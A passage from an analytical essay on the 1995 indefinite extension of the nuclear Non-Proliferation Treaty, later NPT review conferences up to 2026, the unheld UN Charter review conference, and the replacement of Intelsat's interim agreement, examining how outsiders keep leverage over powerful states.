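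Meanwhile Canada was collecting signatures for a draft that simply extended the treaty indefinitely. It had 65 by 1 May and reached 90 on 4 May. Several governments that favoured the draft, including Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland, were slow to sign because they feared that an early majority would cut short the negotiations on disarmament principles. Canada presented its text with 103 sponsors on 5 May, the deadline for proposals.

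Both camps still had reasons to avoid a vote. The parties had never agreed on whether it would be secret. The Non-Aligned countries wanted a secret ballot to protect their members from pressure, while Western governments insisted on an open one. Even some supporters of indefinite extension preferred secrecy. Opponents expected to lose an open vote. Dhanapala feared that a split would damage confidence in the treaty, and he asked for 48 hours to find an agreement.

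Dhanapala had been meeting with about twenty-five delegations, and their talks produced three linked decisions, which strengthened the reviews, listed principles and objectives, and extended the treaty. Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, helped by proposing cross-references between them. In Dhanapala's draft of 7 May, the conference decided "by consensus" that a majority favoured indefinite extension, but he removed those two words after some governments objected. In the final wording, printed in the United Nations' *Final Document* (1995), the treaty continues indefinitely "as a majority exists". Opponents could therefore accept that they were outnumbered without endorsing the result. In *The NPT in 1995*, Kimball and Rydell (2020) describe the outcome as a consensus that a majority existed.

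On 9 May fourteen Arab states nearly upset the arrangement with a draft resolution that criticised Israel by name. Egypt had told the United States the year before that it would not support even a long extension unless Israel took a concrete step towards joining the treaty. The Americans would not let the resolution single out Israel, and the two sides could not agree on naming the region's other non-members too. As a compromise, the conference called on all Middle Eastern states "without exception" to join the treaty and work towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The Arab governments would not sponsor this weaker text, so the United States, Britain and Russia did.

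Shortly after noon on 11 May, Dhanapala told the conference that a majority clearly existed and that he would adopt the three decisions if he heard no objection. Nobody objected, and the resolution on the Middle East followed. States that had let the decisions pass then began to complain. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that Malaysia's delegate declared that the extension "does not have the consensus of the Conference" and that a secret ballot would have turned out differently. Nigeria said it could not support the decision, and Egypt and Syria objected to permanence while Israel remained outside the treaty. In the afternoon session, recorded in the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 18th Meeting* (1995), Iraq's delegate spoke of the "tyranny of the majority". The next day the conference failed to agree on a final declaration about the treaty's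 record, mainly because of disagreement over disarmament.

### What the others received in return

| Subject | What the parties agreed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Complete negotiations on a total ban, with "utmost restraint" by the nuclear powers until it takes effect | No later than 1996 |
| Material for bombs | Begin talks at once on a ban on production, and conclude them early | None |
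| Arsenals | Make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce them, with elimination as the ultimate goal | None |
| Protection from nuclear attack | Consider further steps, which could include a binding treaty | None |
| Nuclear-weapon-free zones | Encourage new ones | More would be "welcome" by 2000 |
| Peaceful technology | Give preference to members without nuclear weapons | None |
| Middle East | Bring every state into the treaty and work towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction | None |
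| Reviews | Hold a preparatory meeting in each of the three years before a review conference | From 1997 |

The test ban was the only disarmament measure with a deadline. Malaysia's delegate said that his group had asked for specific, dated commitments and that the nuclear powers, "seemingly confident of numbers", had refused. The Philippine delegate, whose country had sponsored Canada's draft, dismissed the first two decisions as "sugar-coating" for the third.

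Dhanapala described the extension as legally binding and the decisions on reviews and principles as "politically binding". A government that broke those two decisions could expect protest and a loss of trust, but the other members would still be bound by the treaty. Dhanapala insists that he never meant the decisions to be optional. He is convinced that the parties accepted the extension without a vote only because the two decisions accompanied it.

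Iran's delegate nevertheless called the result a "conditional" indefinite extension. Rauf and Johnson disagree, and the wording supports them: the extension decision mentions the other two decisions only in its preamble, and the sentence that extends the treaty relies only on the existence of a majority. Belize's delegate argued that the nuclear powers held their weapons on trust, and that the other members could revoke the trust if the nuclear powers broke its terms. No clause provides for that. Acronym's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) records that China tested a nuclear weapon on 15 May, four days after the extension was adopted. The test did not put the treaty's duration in question.

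### Whether the non-nuclear states gave up their leverage

By agreeing to make the treaty permanent in 1995, the non-nuclear members gave up their vote on extending it, the only power they had over the treaty that the nuclear states could not veto. Indonesia's delegate said that permanence would "remove the sense of urgency" from Article VI. Syria's delegate warned that members would have to rely entirely on the good faith of the nuclear states to correct the treaty's faults.

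Rolling extensions would have preserved some of that power. Under Indonesia's draft, the members would have decided again around 2020 and 2045 whether to extend the treaty, and the nuclear powers would have known that ninety governments could end it. Review conferences would also have had to set specific objectives. Dhanapala admits that he preferred automatic twenty-five-year periods, because the possibility of a refusal would have given the nuclear powers a substantial reason to keep their commitments.

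That reason would have been weak for most of each period and grown stronger only as the date approached. A government with an annual discount factor of 0.9 gives a loss twenty-five years away about 7 percent of the weight of the same loss today (0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07), and one with a factor of 0.95 gives it about 28 percent. Shorter periods would have kept the pressure higher, but the sponsors of the rolling extension had trouble agreeing on any length.

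A threat to end the treaty might not have been believable even in 2020. Without it, the five nuclear powers would still have had their weapons, while states that had renounced them would have had to worry about their neighbours. Jeffrey Lewis, the host of the podcast, argues that a Libyan bomb would have threatened Chad rather than the United States. Most members were like the outsider in the earlier renewal example, who votes for a closed deal because a lapse would be worse.

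The approaching date still produced results in 1995. The concessions on the test ban, Resolution 984 and Clinton's personal attention all came before the members had decided anything. The most likely explanation is that the conference had more than two choices. Members could credibly threaten to choose a shorter or rolling extension because that would have harmed them far less than ending the treaty. Under Indonesia's draft, the only choice in 2020 would have been to continue the treaty or end it. The rolling extension would therefore have given its supporters less leverage than they already had in 1995.

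Supporters of permanence also argued that it made everyone safer. The delegate of Bangladesh said that any doubt about the treaty's future would weaken it and give non-members an excuse to stay out. He added that an indefinite treaty would also make the nuclear powers' obligations indefinite. The first point is stronger, because a government deciding whether it can do without a bomb wants to know that its neighbours will be bound for decades. Making the nuclear powers' duty to negotiate permanent adds little when that duty has no deadline.

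Members can still withdraw individually, and Dhanapala fears that some eventually will if the nuclear powers persistently fail to disarm. Withdrawal is a poor replacement for a collective vote, because a state that leaves gives up the treaty's protection and attracts suspicion.

It is hard to tell whether the non-nuclear states could have won more concessions. Once Canada had ninety signatures, its side could in principle have extended the treaty without offering anything more. It still needed an outcome without a vote, and Rauf and Johnson estimate that the package persuaded perhaps a third of the members to accept this. The majority may have been less firm than it looked. If 22 of Canada's 111 eventual sponsors had defected in a secret ballot, it would have fallen below ninety. Dhanapala thought some of the sponsors were attracted to Mexico's draft, but that draft also extended the treaty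 indefinitely, so their defection would probably have led to stronger language on disarmament, not a new end date.

### Learning or entrenchment

The time limit only partly fits Koremenos's model, in which states sign for a limited term because they cannot yet tell who will benefit. The German, Italian and Swiss objections of 1967 were about this kind of uncertainty, and by 1995 these governments supported indefinite extension. But Onderco attributes the allies' change of mind partly to American military assistance and protection, and partly to a growing view that nuclear weapons were undesirable. So the allies had learned about the treaty, but the United States had also compensated them for its risks.

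The Non-Aligned countries, by contrast, were disappointed with what the treaty had achieved during its initial term. Malaysia's delegate said that the two largest arsenals held 40,000 warheads, compared with 38,700 in 1970, and that those of the other three nuclear powers had grown from 400 to almost 1,200. These figures don't reflect the reductions that the United States and Russia had begun by then, but they explain the disappointment. As in Koremenos's model, the disappointed states used the end of the term to renegotiate, but they obtained only new promises, and the treaty became permanent with its text unchanged.

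This is why other scholars see the extension as entrenchment. *A subtle call to greatness*, an article on American power after the Cold War, argues that the United States "seized control" of the non-proliferation regime in 1995. The lobbying, the resistance to a secret ballot and the refusal to accept dates for disarmament fit this view.

Onderco finds both explanations incomplete. The United States could never have coerced every opponent, and the usual account of why institutions last explains why the treaty survived but not why it was extended indefinitely. He argues that the Americans won over a few well-connected partners who brought others with them. The Europeans used démarches, threats and inducements with neighbouring countries. South Africa split the Non-Aligned Movement. Egypt helped contain Arab opposition in return for the resolution on the Middle East.

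The participants put more emphasis on persuasion. Rauf and Johnson believe that most governments decided for themselves that their security required an indefinite or a rolling extension, although they also say that powerful states got their way because vital interests were at stake. Both Rauf and Dhanapala had worked for the outcome they describe, so they had some reason to play down the pressure. But their account of the Non-Aligned Movement's divisions agrees with Onderco's, which draws on archives and interviews with many of those involved.

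The members wanted the treaty to continue, apart from a few Arab states that objected to any extension while Israel stayed outside it, and learning largely explains this. Organisation decided whether the treaty would continue with or without another decision date, and it favoured the states with least to gain from another vote. Rauf and Johnson think that a rolling extension might have won wider support if the Non-Aligned leaders had proposed it months earlier. Supporters of the rolling extension agreed on twenty-five-year periods only at Bandung, in the second week of the conference, when Canada was already collecting signatures.

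## Whether review conferences hold the powerful to their promises

After 1995 the NPT's members could no longer threaten to let the treaty end, so the five-yearly review conference became their main chance to press the nuclear powers on disarmament. The reviews have produced long lists of commitments, and the nuclear powers have carried out a few of them. When the United Nations was founded in 1945, smaller states similarly accepted the great powers' veto in return for the prospect of a conference to reconsider it, but that conference has never met.

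### What a review can decide

A review conference usually lasts four weeks. Three main committees cover disarmament, inspections and peaceful nuclear energy, and delegates try to combine the committees' work into a final document. They can use it to assess how members have carried out the treaty and to agree on further steps. They cannot amend the treaty or penalise anyone, and a final document, like the decisions of 1995, is only politically binding.

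The rules require members to make every effort to reach consensus but allow a vote if that fails, as the Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000) explains. Members have never adopted a final document by vote. A majority could pass a strong text on disarmament, but the nuclear powers would disown it, and the text's authority depends on their agreement. Because members don't resort to a vote, a single government can block a final document. Of the eleven conferences since 1975, only those of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010 agreed on a full final document.

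When the 2026 conference ended without consensus, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded reporters that the members' "legal commitments and obligations" remained, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). But a failed conference affects nuclear and non-nuclear members unequally. Inspectors keep checking the states without nuclear weapons whether or not a conference succeeds. Those states use the reviews to try to turn the nuclear powers' vague duty under Article VI into definite steps, and each failure leaves that duty vague for another five years.

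### The stronger process of 1995

The members tried to make the reviews more demanding when they extended the treaty. Under the decision reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *1995 NPT Review Conference, the Package of Decisions Adopted*, a preparatory committee meets for about ten working days in each of the three years before a conference. The committee was to discuss how to carry out the treaty and to make recommendations, whereas earlier preparatory meetings had mostly settled procedure. The conferences were to "look forward as well as back" and could set up smaller bodies on particular subjects.

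The new meetings soon ran into trouble. The first, in 1997, produced a chairman's paper that members had not formally agreed to. The second, in Geneva in 1998, closed after midnight with only a few procedural decisions. The United States and Egypt had fallen out over the status of the 1995 resolution on the Middle East, but the Acronym Institute thought the meeting would have failed anyway. In its view, the nuclear powers regretted conceding so much in 1995 and were resisting anything that others could use to put pressure on them. The institute favoured disarmament, so it was not neutral, but later meetings fit its account. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* reports that the last preparatory meeting before the 2026 conference also ended without recommendations, and that members did not adopt the chair's draft decision on strengthening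 the reviews.

### What became of the 1995 promises

In the preamble to the partial test ban of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain declared that they were determined to keep negotiating until all nuclear tests had ended "for all time". The NPT's preamble recalled that pledge five years later. In 1995 the NPT's members finally set a date, asking for a complete test ban treaty to be finished by 1996.

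Negotiators met the deadline. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, recounts how the talks in Geneva ended in August 1996 without consensus, chiefly because India objected. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where 158 states voted for it and only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996.

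The nuclear powers had also promised "utmost restraint" until the test ban took effect. France nevertheless exploded six devices in the Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996, and China kept testing until July 1996.

The test ban treaty is not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications as of September 2026. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and no president has asked it to vote again.

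Even so, North Korea is the only country to have tested a nuclear weapon this century, and a worldwide network of stations monitors for explosions. This restraint may not last. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon denied any such plan, and the United States had not tested by late September 2026. Nakamitsu warned in August that one new test could lead to others (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

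The test ban is the best evidence that a promise with a deadline can work, and negotiators finished it after the non-nuclear states had given up their vote on extension. But it was also the promise that demanded least of the nuclear powers, because a test ban restrains a country that has finished testing much less than one that has never tested. The United States had exploded more than a thousand devices and could go on improving its weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. According to IPPNW, one objection at the time was that the treaty fixed each nuclear state at the level it had reached.

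The promised talks on ending production of the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in bombs had no such deadline. They were to begin immediately in 1995 but have still not started in earnest. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that works by consensus, set up a committee in 1998 that met for a few weeks. In 2009 the Conference again agreed to start talks but did not. Pakistan has since blocked them because a ban on new production would leave India with the larger stock. The nuclear powers are therefore not the only obstacle, and four of them say they have stopped producing this material for weapons.

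The American and Russian arsenals did shrink. Together the two countries now hold a little over 10,000 warheads, including retired ones awaiting dismantling, which is nearly three-quarters below the figure that Malaysia's delegate gave in 1995. The reviews seem to deserve little credit for this, because Washington and Moscow had begun the reductions before 1995 and made them through their own treaties and decisions. China's arsenal has grown from a little over 200 warheads in 1995 to more than 600.

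The promise on the Middle East has fared worst. Israel remains outside the NPT. The 2010 conference called for a meeting in 2012 on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction, with Russia, Britain and the United States among its conveners. Weeks before the end of that year, the United States announced that the meeting would not take place. Arab states turned to the General Assembly, which in 2018 asked the Secretary-General to hold annual talks. These began in 2019 without Israel or the United States.

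The 1995 decision had also said that more nuclear-weapon-free zones by 2000 would be welcome. Southeast Asian states signed a treaty creating one in December 1995, and African states signed another in April 1996. The states in each region could do this among themselves, but the nuclear powers were meant to ratify protocols respecting the zones, and thirty years later not all of them have done so.

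### Six conferences since 1995

| Conference | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Final document with 13 steps towards disarmament | The nuclear powers agreed to an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals |
| 2005 | No agreed document | Members spent more than two weeks on the agenda and other procedure |
| 2010 | Action plan with 64 items | Members agreed on all three subjects and on a 2012 meeting about the Middle East |
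| 2015 | No agreed document | The United States rejected a plan for a Middle East conference |
| 2022 | No agreed document | Russia rejected references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied |
| 2026 | No agreed document | The United States and Iran disagreed over wording on Iran |

The thirteen steps of 2000 were the most specific disarmament commitments the reviews had produced. Under them, the Conference on Disarmament was to aim to finish the treaty on bomb material within five years, and the United States and Russia were to bring their START II arms treaty into force while preserving the ABM Treaty. Within about two years the United States had left the ABM Treaty, and Russia abandoned START II the next day. The 2005 conference stalled partly because the American delegation did not want to reaffirm what its predecessors had accepted in 2000, while Egypt and others insisted on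 it. Iran, whose secret nuclear work had recently come to light, resisted attention to its own record.

The 2010 conference went better, helped by a new American president who supported disarmament and by New START, signed weeks earlier. Twenty-two of its 64 actions concerned disarmament, but most of these had no deadline. One action with a deadline required the nuclear powers to report in 2014 on their progress, and all five did.

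In 2026 the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft unusually early. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the text shrank from thirteen pages to eight over four weeks. The nuclear powers disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, notes that the final draft did not even ask them to begin negotiations, and instead called for "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control talks.

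The deleted passages included the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. In 1995, many governments had accepted a permanent treaty on the understanding that the nuclear powers' special status would not be permanent. In 2026, the conference president could not keep a sentence to that effect in a non-binding document.

The dispute over Iran prevented consensus. American and Israeli forces had attacked Iranian nuclear sites that were under international inspection. Iran wanted the conference to condemn the attacks, while the United States wanted it to declare that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". On 22 May, Viet concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward. The American delegate said that Iran had held the other members hostage, and questioned whether the reviews were still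 relevant. Iran's delegate blamed the attackers.

Iran may not have been the only obstacle. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy 2026), an eyewitness account of the last day, describes several unresolved disputes and widespread indifference to a text that had lost most of its content. The section on reforming the reviews had been the most useful part. Earlier drafts required the nuclear powers to present national reports in interactive sessions in every review cycle. The last draft required this only in the next cycle, in closed sessions without the interaction.

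### How blame works under consensus

Elbahtimy explains that the president's choice mattered because a president can formally propose a text that most members accept, which forces any government that wants to stop it to object in public. No delegation likes to be the only one objecting, but the effect of that embarrassment depends on who else objects.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would lose 10 by accepting a firm commitment and 12 in blame by blocking it alone and in public. It would accept. If five governments block the commitment together and share the blame equally, each loses only 2.4, so they all refuse. If the conference president never proposes the text, each loses even less, because it can blame the others. A government that prefers to look cooperative can accept a promise with no deadline, since nobody can easily show when it has broken one.

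The record suggests that shame has some force against a single government. It helped in 1999, when members adopted a thin preparatory report partly because nobody wanted to be blamed for another collapse. It is much weaker against five nuclear powers that edit a draft together before anyone votes on it.

In 2026, consensus also protected wording that other states wanted. The United States tried to remove support for the test ban from the draft, but the large majority that favours the ban kept that support in. Consensus lets powerful states block new commitments, but they may have trouble deleting old ones.

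### The Charter review that never met

At the San Francisco conference of 1945, where fifty states wrote the UN Charter, most delegations disliked giving the Security Council's five permanent members a veto. Finkelstein (1955) attributed their resentment to the implication that they would be permanently inferior. They accepted the veto, within limits, as necessary. At the UN General Assembly's *543rd Plenary Meeting* (1955), Iraq's delegate recalled that the choice had been "either the veto or no United Nations".

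The promise they received was narrower than its supporters often suggest. FPIF's *Momentum Finally to Change the UN Charter*, an essay from a progressive American foreign-policy site, describes a bargain in which a review conference would be held within ten years. Article 109 gave members an opportunity to call one, but no guarantee:

- At any time, two-thirds of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council could call a conference to review the Charter. The seven did not have to include the permanent members. (The number is now nine, because the Council has grown.)
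- If no conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, the question would go on that session's agenda automatically, and a simple majority of the Assembly could call one, again with any seven Council members.
- Any change the conference recommended would take effect only when two-thirds of all members had ratified it, including all five permanent members.

The great powers therefore gave up their veto over holding a review conference but kept it over the results. John Foster Dulles, an American delegate in 1945, later admitted that the UN Charter could not have won acceptance without the promise of a review.

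As promised, the question of whether to hold a review conference went on the UN General Assembly's agenda at its tenth session, in 1955. New Zealand's delegate told the Assembly that members were carrying out an important decision of the founders. Iraq wanted a review but conceded that the time was wrong, and co-sponsored a compromise. Denmark opposed even the compromise. Its delegate argued that the permanent members would never agree to give up the veto, and that a conference would only worsen Cold War disputes.

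The United States had its own reasons to like the compromise. A State Department paper from that year describes a plan to support a decision to hold a conference and have a commission recommend the time and place. American diplomats would find small and middle-sized states to sponsor the resolution and would avoid discussing what a review should change.

On 21 November the Assembly decided that a conference "shall be held at an appropriate time" and set up a committee of all the members to choose the date. The Security Council concurred on 16 December, so the outsiders had won the vote using the founders' mechanism as written. The Soviet Union voted against and France abstained, but neither could stop the decision, as Sharei (2026) points out in *Reviving Article 109*.

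The conference never took place. The committee was due to report in 1957, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1957), but the committee could not agree on a date for the conference. The Assembly renewed the committee's mandate six times by 1965. In 1967 it decided to keep the committee "in being", with no deadline for another report.

The members had scheduled a vote on whether to hold a review conference but had set no date for the conference. After 1955 nothing forced a decision, and any government that preferred to wait could say the time was not appropriate. The easier majority rule applied only to the 1955 session, so a new decision today needs two-thirds of the Assembly. Sharei thinks the 1955 decision still stands and members need only act on it, but lawyers have questioned whether the Assembly could validly decide on a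 conference without fixing its date.

The missing date is probably only part of the explanation. Denmark was right that a conference could not remove the veto without the consent of the states that held it. Smaller states also got part of what they wanted another way, when the Assembly voted in 1963 to enlarge the Security Council from eleven seats to fifteen. Of the five permanent members, France and the Soviet Union voted against and the United States and Britain abstained, but all five ratified the change within two years. UN membership had more than doubled, and Sharei argues that an isolated holdout would have suffered politically.

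That episode shows that great powers sometimes give in to a large majority, even on a text they dislike. But all four new seats were temporary and had no veto, while the permanent members kept theirs. The enlargement may also have eased the pressure for a full review.

Campaigners have recently returned to the idea of a Charter review conference. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, does not expect an amendment, but argues that a conference would let the wider membership set out the changes it seeks and oblige the five permanent members to answer in public. The NPT reviews already do much the same.

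### What outsiders did instead

Some non-nuclear states went to court over disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously advised the General Assembly that states have a duty to conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament as well as to pursue them. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 bombs, sued the nuclear-armed states for failing in that duty. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction, and in 2016 the judges dismissed all three cases, finding that no legal dispute had existed before the suits. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

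Other states wrote a treaty of their own. The 2010 review document expressed concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of nuclear weapons, and Norway, Mexico and Austria followed up with conferences on the subject. In 2016 the General Assembly voted to open negotiations on a ban. The talks followed the Assembly's rules, so a majority could adopt a text. The nuclear powers stayed away, and in July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It took effect in January 2021, and more than seventy states have joined.

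Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons may not possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or help anyone else to do so. Nuclear-armed states can join, and at a 2022 meeting described by UNODA, members set deadlines for any that joins to take its weapons out of service and destroy them, with at most ten years for destruction. The treaty's text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), also requires members to designate an international authority to verify that the state has eliminated its weapons programme for good. These terms are far more precise than Article VI of the NPT, but no nuclear-armed state has accepted them.

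The ban treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Its members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, including a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They postponed the trust fund that would help pay for it. The declaration attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported. Members reached consensus more easily than at the NPT conference in May, largely because the states with most to lose were absent.

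The ban's supporters hope that it will make nuclear weapons disreputable over time, as earlier treaties did with landmines and chemical arms. It offers a competing standard, and the 2026 NPT draft still mentioned the ban after all the cuts. But it has not reduced any arsenal. Its members have also stayed in the NPT and kept their promise not to build bombs, which gives the nuclear powers no new reason to bargain.

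### Whether the reviews are worth having

Defenders of the reviews can point to the information they produce. Four of the five nuclear powers gave more detail about their disarmament measures in 1999 than they had before, and the common reports of 2014 followed directly from the 2010 plan. At the reviews, other states also learn who opposes what and form coalitions. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six countries from different regions, negotiated much of the 2000 text with the nuclear powers and still acts together. The next conference is fixed for 2031, with preparatory meetings from 2028, regardless of what happens before then, whereas reformers of the Charter have had no such fixed date since 1955.

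The reviews also give outsiders language and deadlines to use elsewhere. A phrase from the 2010 review helped to produce the ban treaty, and the deadline set in 1995 gave the General Assembly a reason to adopt the test ban treaty when consensus failed in Geneva. In both cases, though, the decisive step took place in the Assembly, where no state has a veto.

Critics answer that the process lets the nuclear powers renew promises instead of keeping them. The test ban, for example, appeared in the preambles of the 1963 and 1968 treaties, the decisions of 1995, the steps of 2000 and the actions of 2010. Each conference takes the other members years of diplomatic effort, and when it succeeds they must welcome commitments they already had. According to InDepthNews (2026), the American delegation said at the close of the 2026 conference that the NPT is "not the nuclear disarmament treaty", which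 suggests that the United States had little to fear from the review.

Before the 2026 conference, some specialists argued that it did not need a final document to succeed, because inspections and nuclear cooperation would continue without one. Elbahtimy calls this a "self-soothing argument" and thinks repeated failure erodes the treaty's political authority. He is probably right about the long run, but gradual erosion puts little pressure on the nuclear powers, which can tolerate it for years and would lose less than the other members if the treaty collapsed.

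For states that have already given up their vote on the treaty's duration, review conferences are better than nothing, and abolishing them would not bring the vote back. But those states gave up the vote partly in return for stronger reviews, and any one nuclear power can block a review's result. The exchange might have been reasonable if failure had carried some consequence, such as an automatic new vote on extension after two conferences without progress on disarmament. Nobody secured one, and the last three conferences have failed.

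## Interim agreements that were replaced as promised

The founders of Intelsat, the consortium that built the first worldwide system of communications satellites, wrote the date of a conference on a permanent agreement into their interim agreement of 1964. The conference opened on time, and in 1973, later than planned, a permanent agreement replaced the interim one and capped the American vote at 40 percent. By contrast, the conference to review the UN Charter never met, partly because members voted to hold one without setting a date. The Joint Plan of Action, a six-month deal of November 2013 on Iran's nuclear programme, was also replaced late, in July 2015, by the fuller agreement its parties had promised.

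### Comsat's majority

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with a mandate to build a global satellite system with other countries. The US government wanted a quick success in the space race and a system that would reach developing countries before Soviet influence did. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how American officials chose to negotiate only with western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. They kept the talks out of the United Nations, where developing countries would probably have asked for one vote per country.

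The interim agreements took effect on the day they opened for signature, 20 August 1964. Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), each member's votes equalled its share of the costs, which negotiators had based on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic. Comsat, representing the United States, had about 61 percent. Members that joined later could have no more than 17 percent between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, so Comsat could never fall below about 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83). Forethought gives Comsat's starting share as 60.1 percent, which is inconsistent with the 50.5 percent floor it also reports.

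Comsat could settle routine matters alone. On fourteen kinds of important decision, such as the type of satellite, it needed votes worth 12.5 points from other members. For some of these decisions, 8.5 points were enough if the committee had not agreed after sixty days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5, so in those cases Comsat could go ahead without any European vote. No decision could pass against Comsat. As manager, it was also responsible for designing, building and running the satellites.

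### The timetable in Article IX

Article IX set three dates:

- A committee of the members had to report on permanent arrangements within a year of the global system starting to work, and by 1 January 1969 at the latest. The report had to reflect "all shades of opinion".
- The US government had to convene a conference within three months of the report.
- The parties were to seek to have the permanent arrangements in force by 1 January 1970.

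The article also set some terms of the new arrangements in advance. They had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. They also had to protect members' investments and give every party a chance to contribute to general policy.

Article XV favoured Comsat because it kept the interim agreement in force until a new one replaced it. If the talks failed, Comsat would keep its majority and its job, so the United States could apparently have stalled indefinitely.

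According to Forethought, the promise to renegotiate was mainly a concession to the Europeans, in return for a quick deal on American terms. All sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position later. American negotiators therefore wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

This reverses the usual commitment problem, in which outsiders lose leverage while they wait. In the earlier illustration, staying closed was worth 100 to the leaders. If the penalty that outsiders can impose starts at 80 and grows by 10 percent a year, the leaders would refuse to open at the signing. But the penalty passes 100 after about 2.3 years (80 × 1.1ᵗ = 100), so a promise to open at any date after that is believable.

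### Three years late

The committee delivered its report in December 1968 and the conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969, so the members met the first two target dates. The first chairman of the American delegation, Leonard Marks, thought one session would be enough, and President Nixon expected the talks to end that year. Abbott Washburn, who led the delegation from December 1969, recalls in Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that the talks took 27 months. Delegates agreed on the text in May 1971, and it opened for signature that August. Two-thirds of the members had signed by December 1972, and the permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, a little over three years after the target.

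The two sides began far apart. The American proposal of October 1967, reproduced in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*, described the existing structure as a success. It would have kept Comsat as manager and capped any member's vote at 50 percent, but it also required a two-thirds majority for every substantive decision, so a member with half the votes could still have blocked any of them. By the time of the conference, American officials had softened their position slightly, writing in *INTELSAT Conference Issues* that Comsat should stay on "at least for the present".

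Most of the others wanted Intelsat to have its own staff and to take control quickly. Washburn remembers delegates arguing for days, and sometimes weeks, over single rules. Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970 with a compromise package, and delegates spent another year on the issues it left open.

### What the other members could threaten

In 1964 the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. By 1968 France and Germany were developing their own satellite, Symphonie. France wanted Intelsat to become a loose confederation of three regional systems, in which it would dominate Europe and Africa. The Soviet Union had proposed a competing network, Intersputnik.

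In *INTELSAT Conference*, a 1968 White House memorandum, J. D. O'Connell, the director of the Office of Telecommunications Management, warned that any regional satellite system endangered "the entire INTELSAT structure". He expected the countries that used satellites most to design systems for themselves and serve smaller countries only when it suited them. He proposed that the United States refuse to launch such satellites, because no other Western country could.

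Not all the Americans agreed. The day before, O'Connell's adviser, J. J. O'Malley, had reported that Comsat's own negotiator, John Johnson, favoured accepting a European proposal for regional systems (O'Malley 1968, *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968*). The proposal would have required consulting Intelsat but would not have allowed it to refuse. O'Malley recommended voting against it.

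The threat of rival satellites was therefore real but limited, because Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979 and Symphonie went up on an American rocket in 1974. If this had been the only pressure, the United States could probably have held out longer.

The United States also needed the other members' continuing cooperation. Satellites are of little use without ground stations, which other governments had to build or permit. Radio frequencies were allocated by an international body in which each country had one vote. The United States also wanted the system to win it friends, which a network that members resented would have done poorly. Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended.

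Washburn thinks Comsat's managers saw that the organisation had to change. American traffic was growing, but more slowly than other countries' combined traffic, so Comsat's share of use would fall anyway. Washburn was defending an agreement he had negotiated, but the interim rules support part of his explanation. They guaranteed Comsat a majority of the votes however far its share of the traffic fell, and that guarantee would have become harder to justify each year.

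### What the United States gave up

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest member's vote | About 61 percent at first, never below a majority | At most 40 percent |
| Power to block | Comsat alone could block any decision | Comsat needed allies |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat on contract until 1979, then Intelsat's own executive |
| Bodies with one vote per member | None | An assembly of governments and a yearly meeting of investors |
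| Separate regional systems | Barred | Possible after consultation |

Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), a board of about twenty governors made most decisions. If the governors were not unanimous, a motion could pass with the support of either four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however few votes they held. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could therefore outvote Comsat, which needed three others on its side to block a motion.

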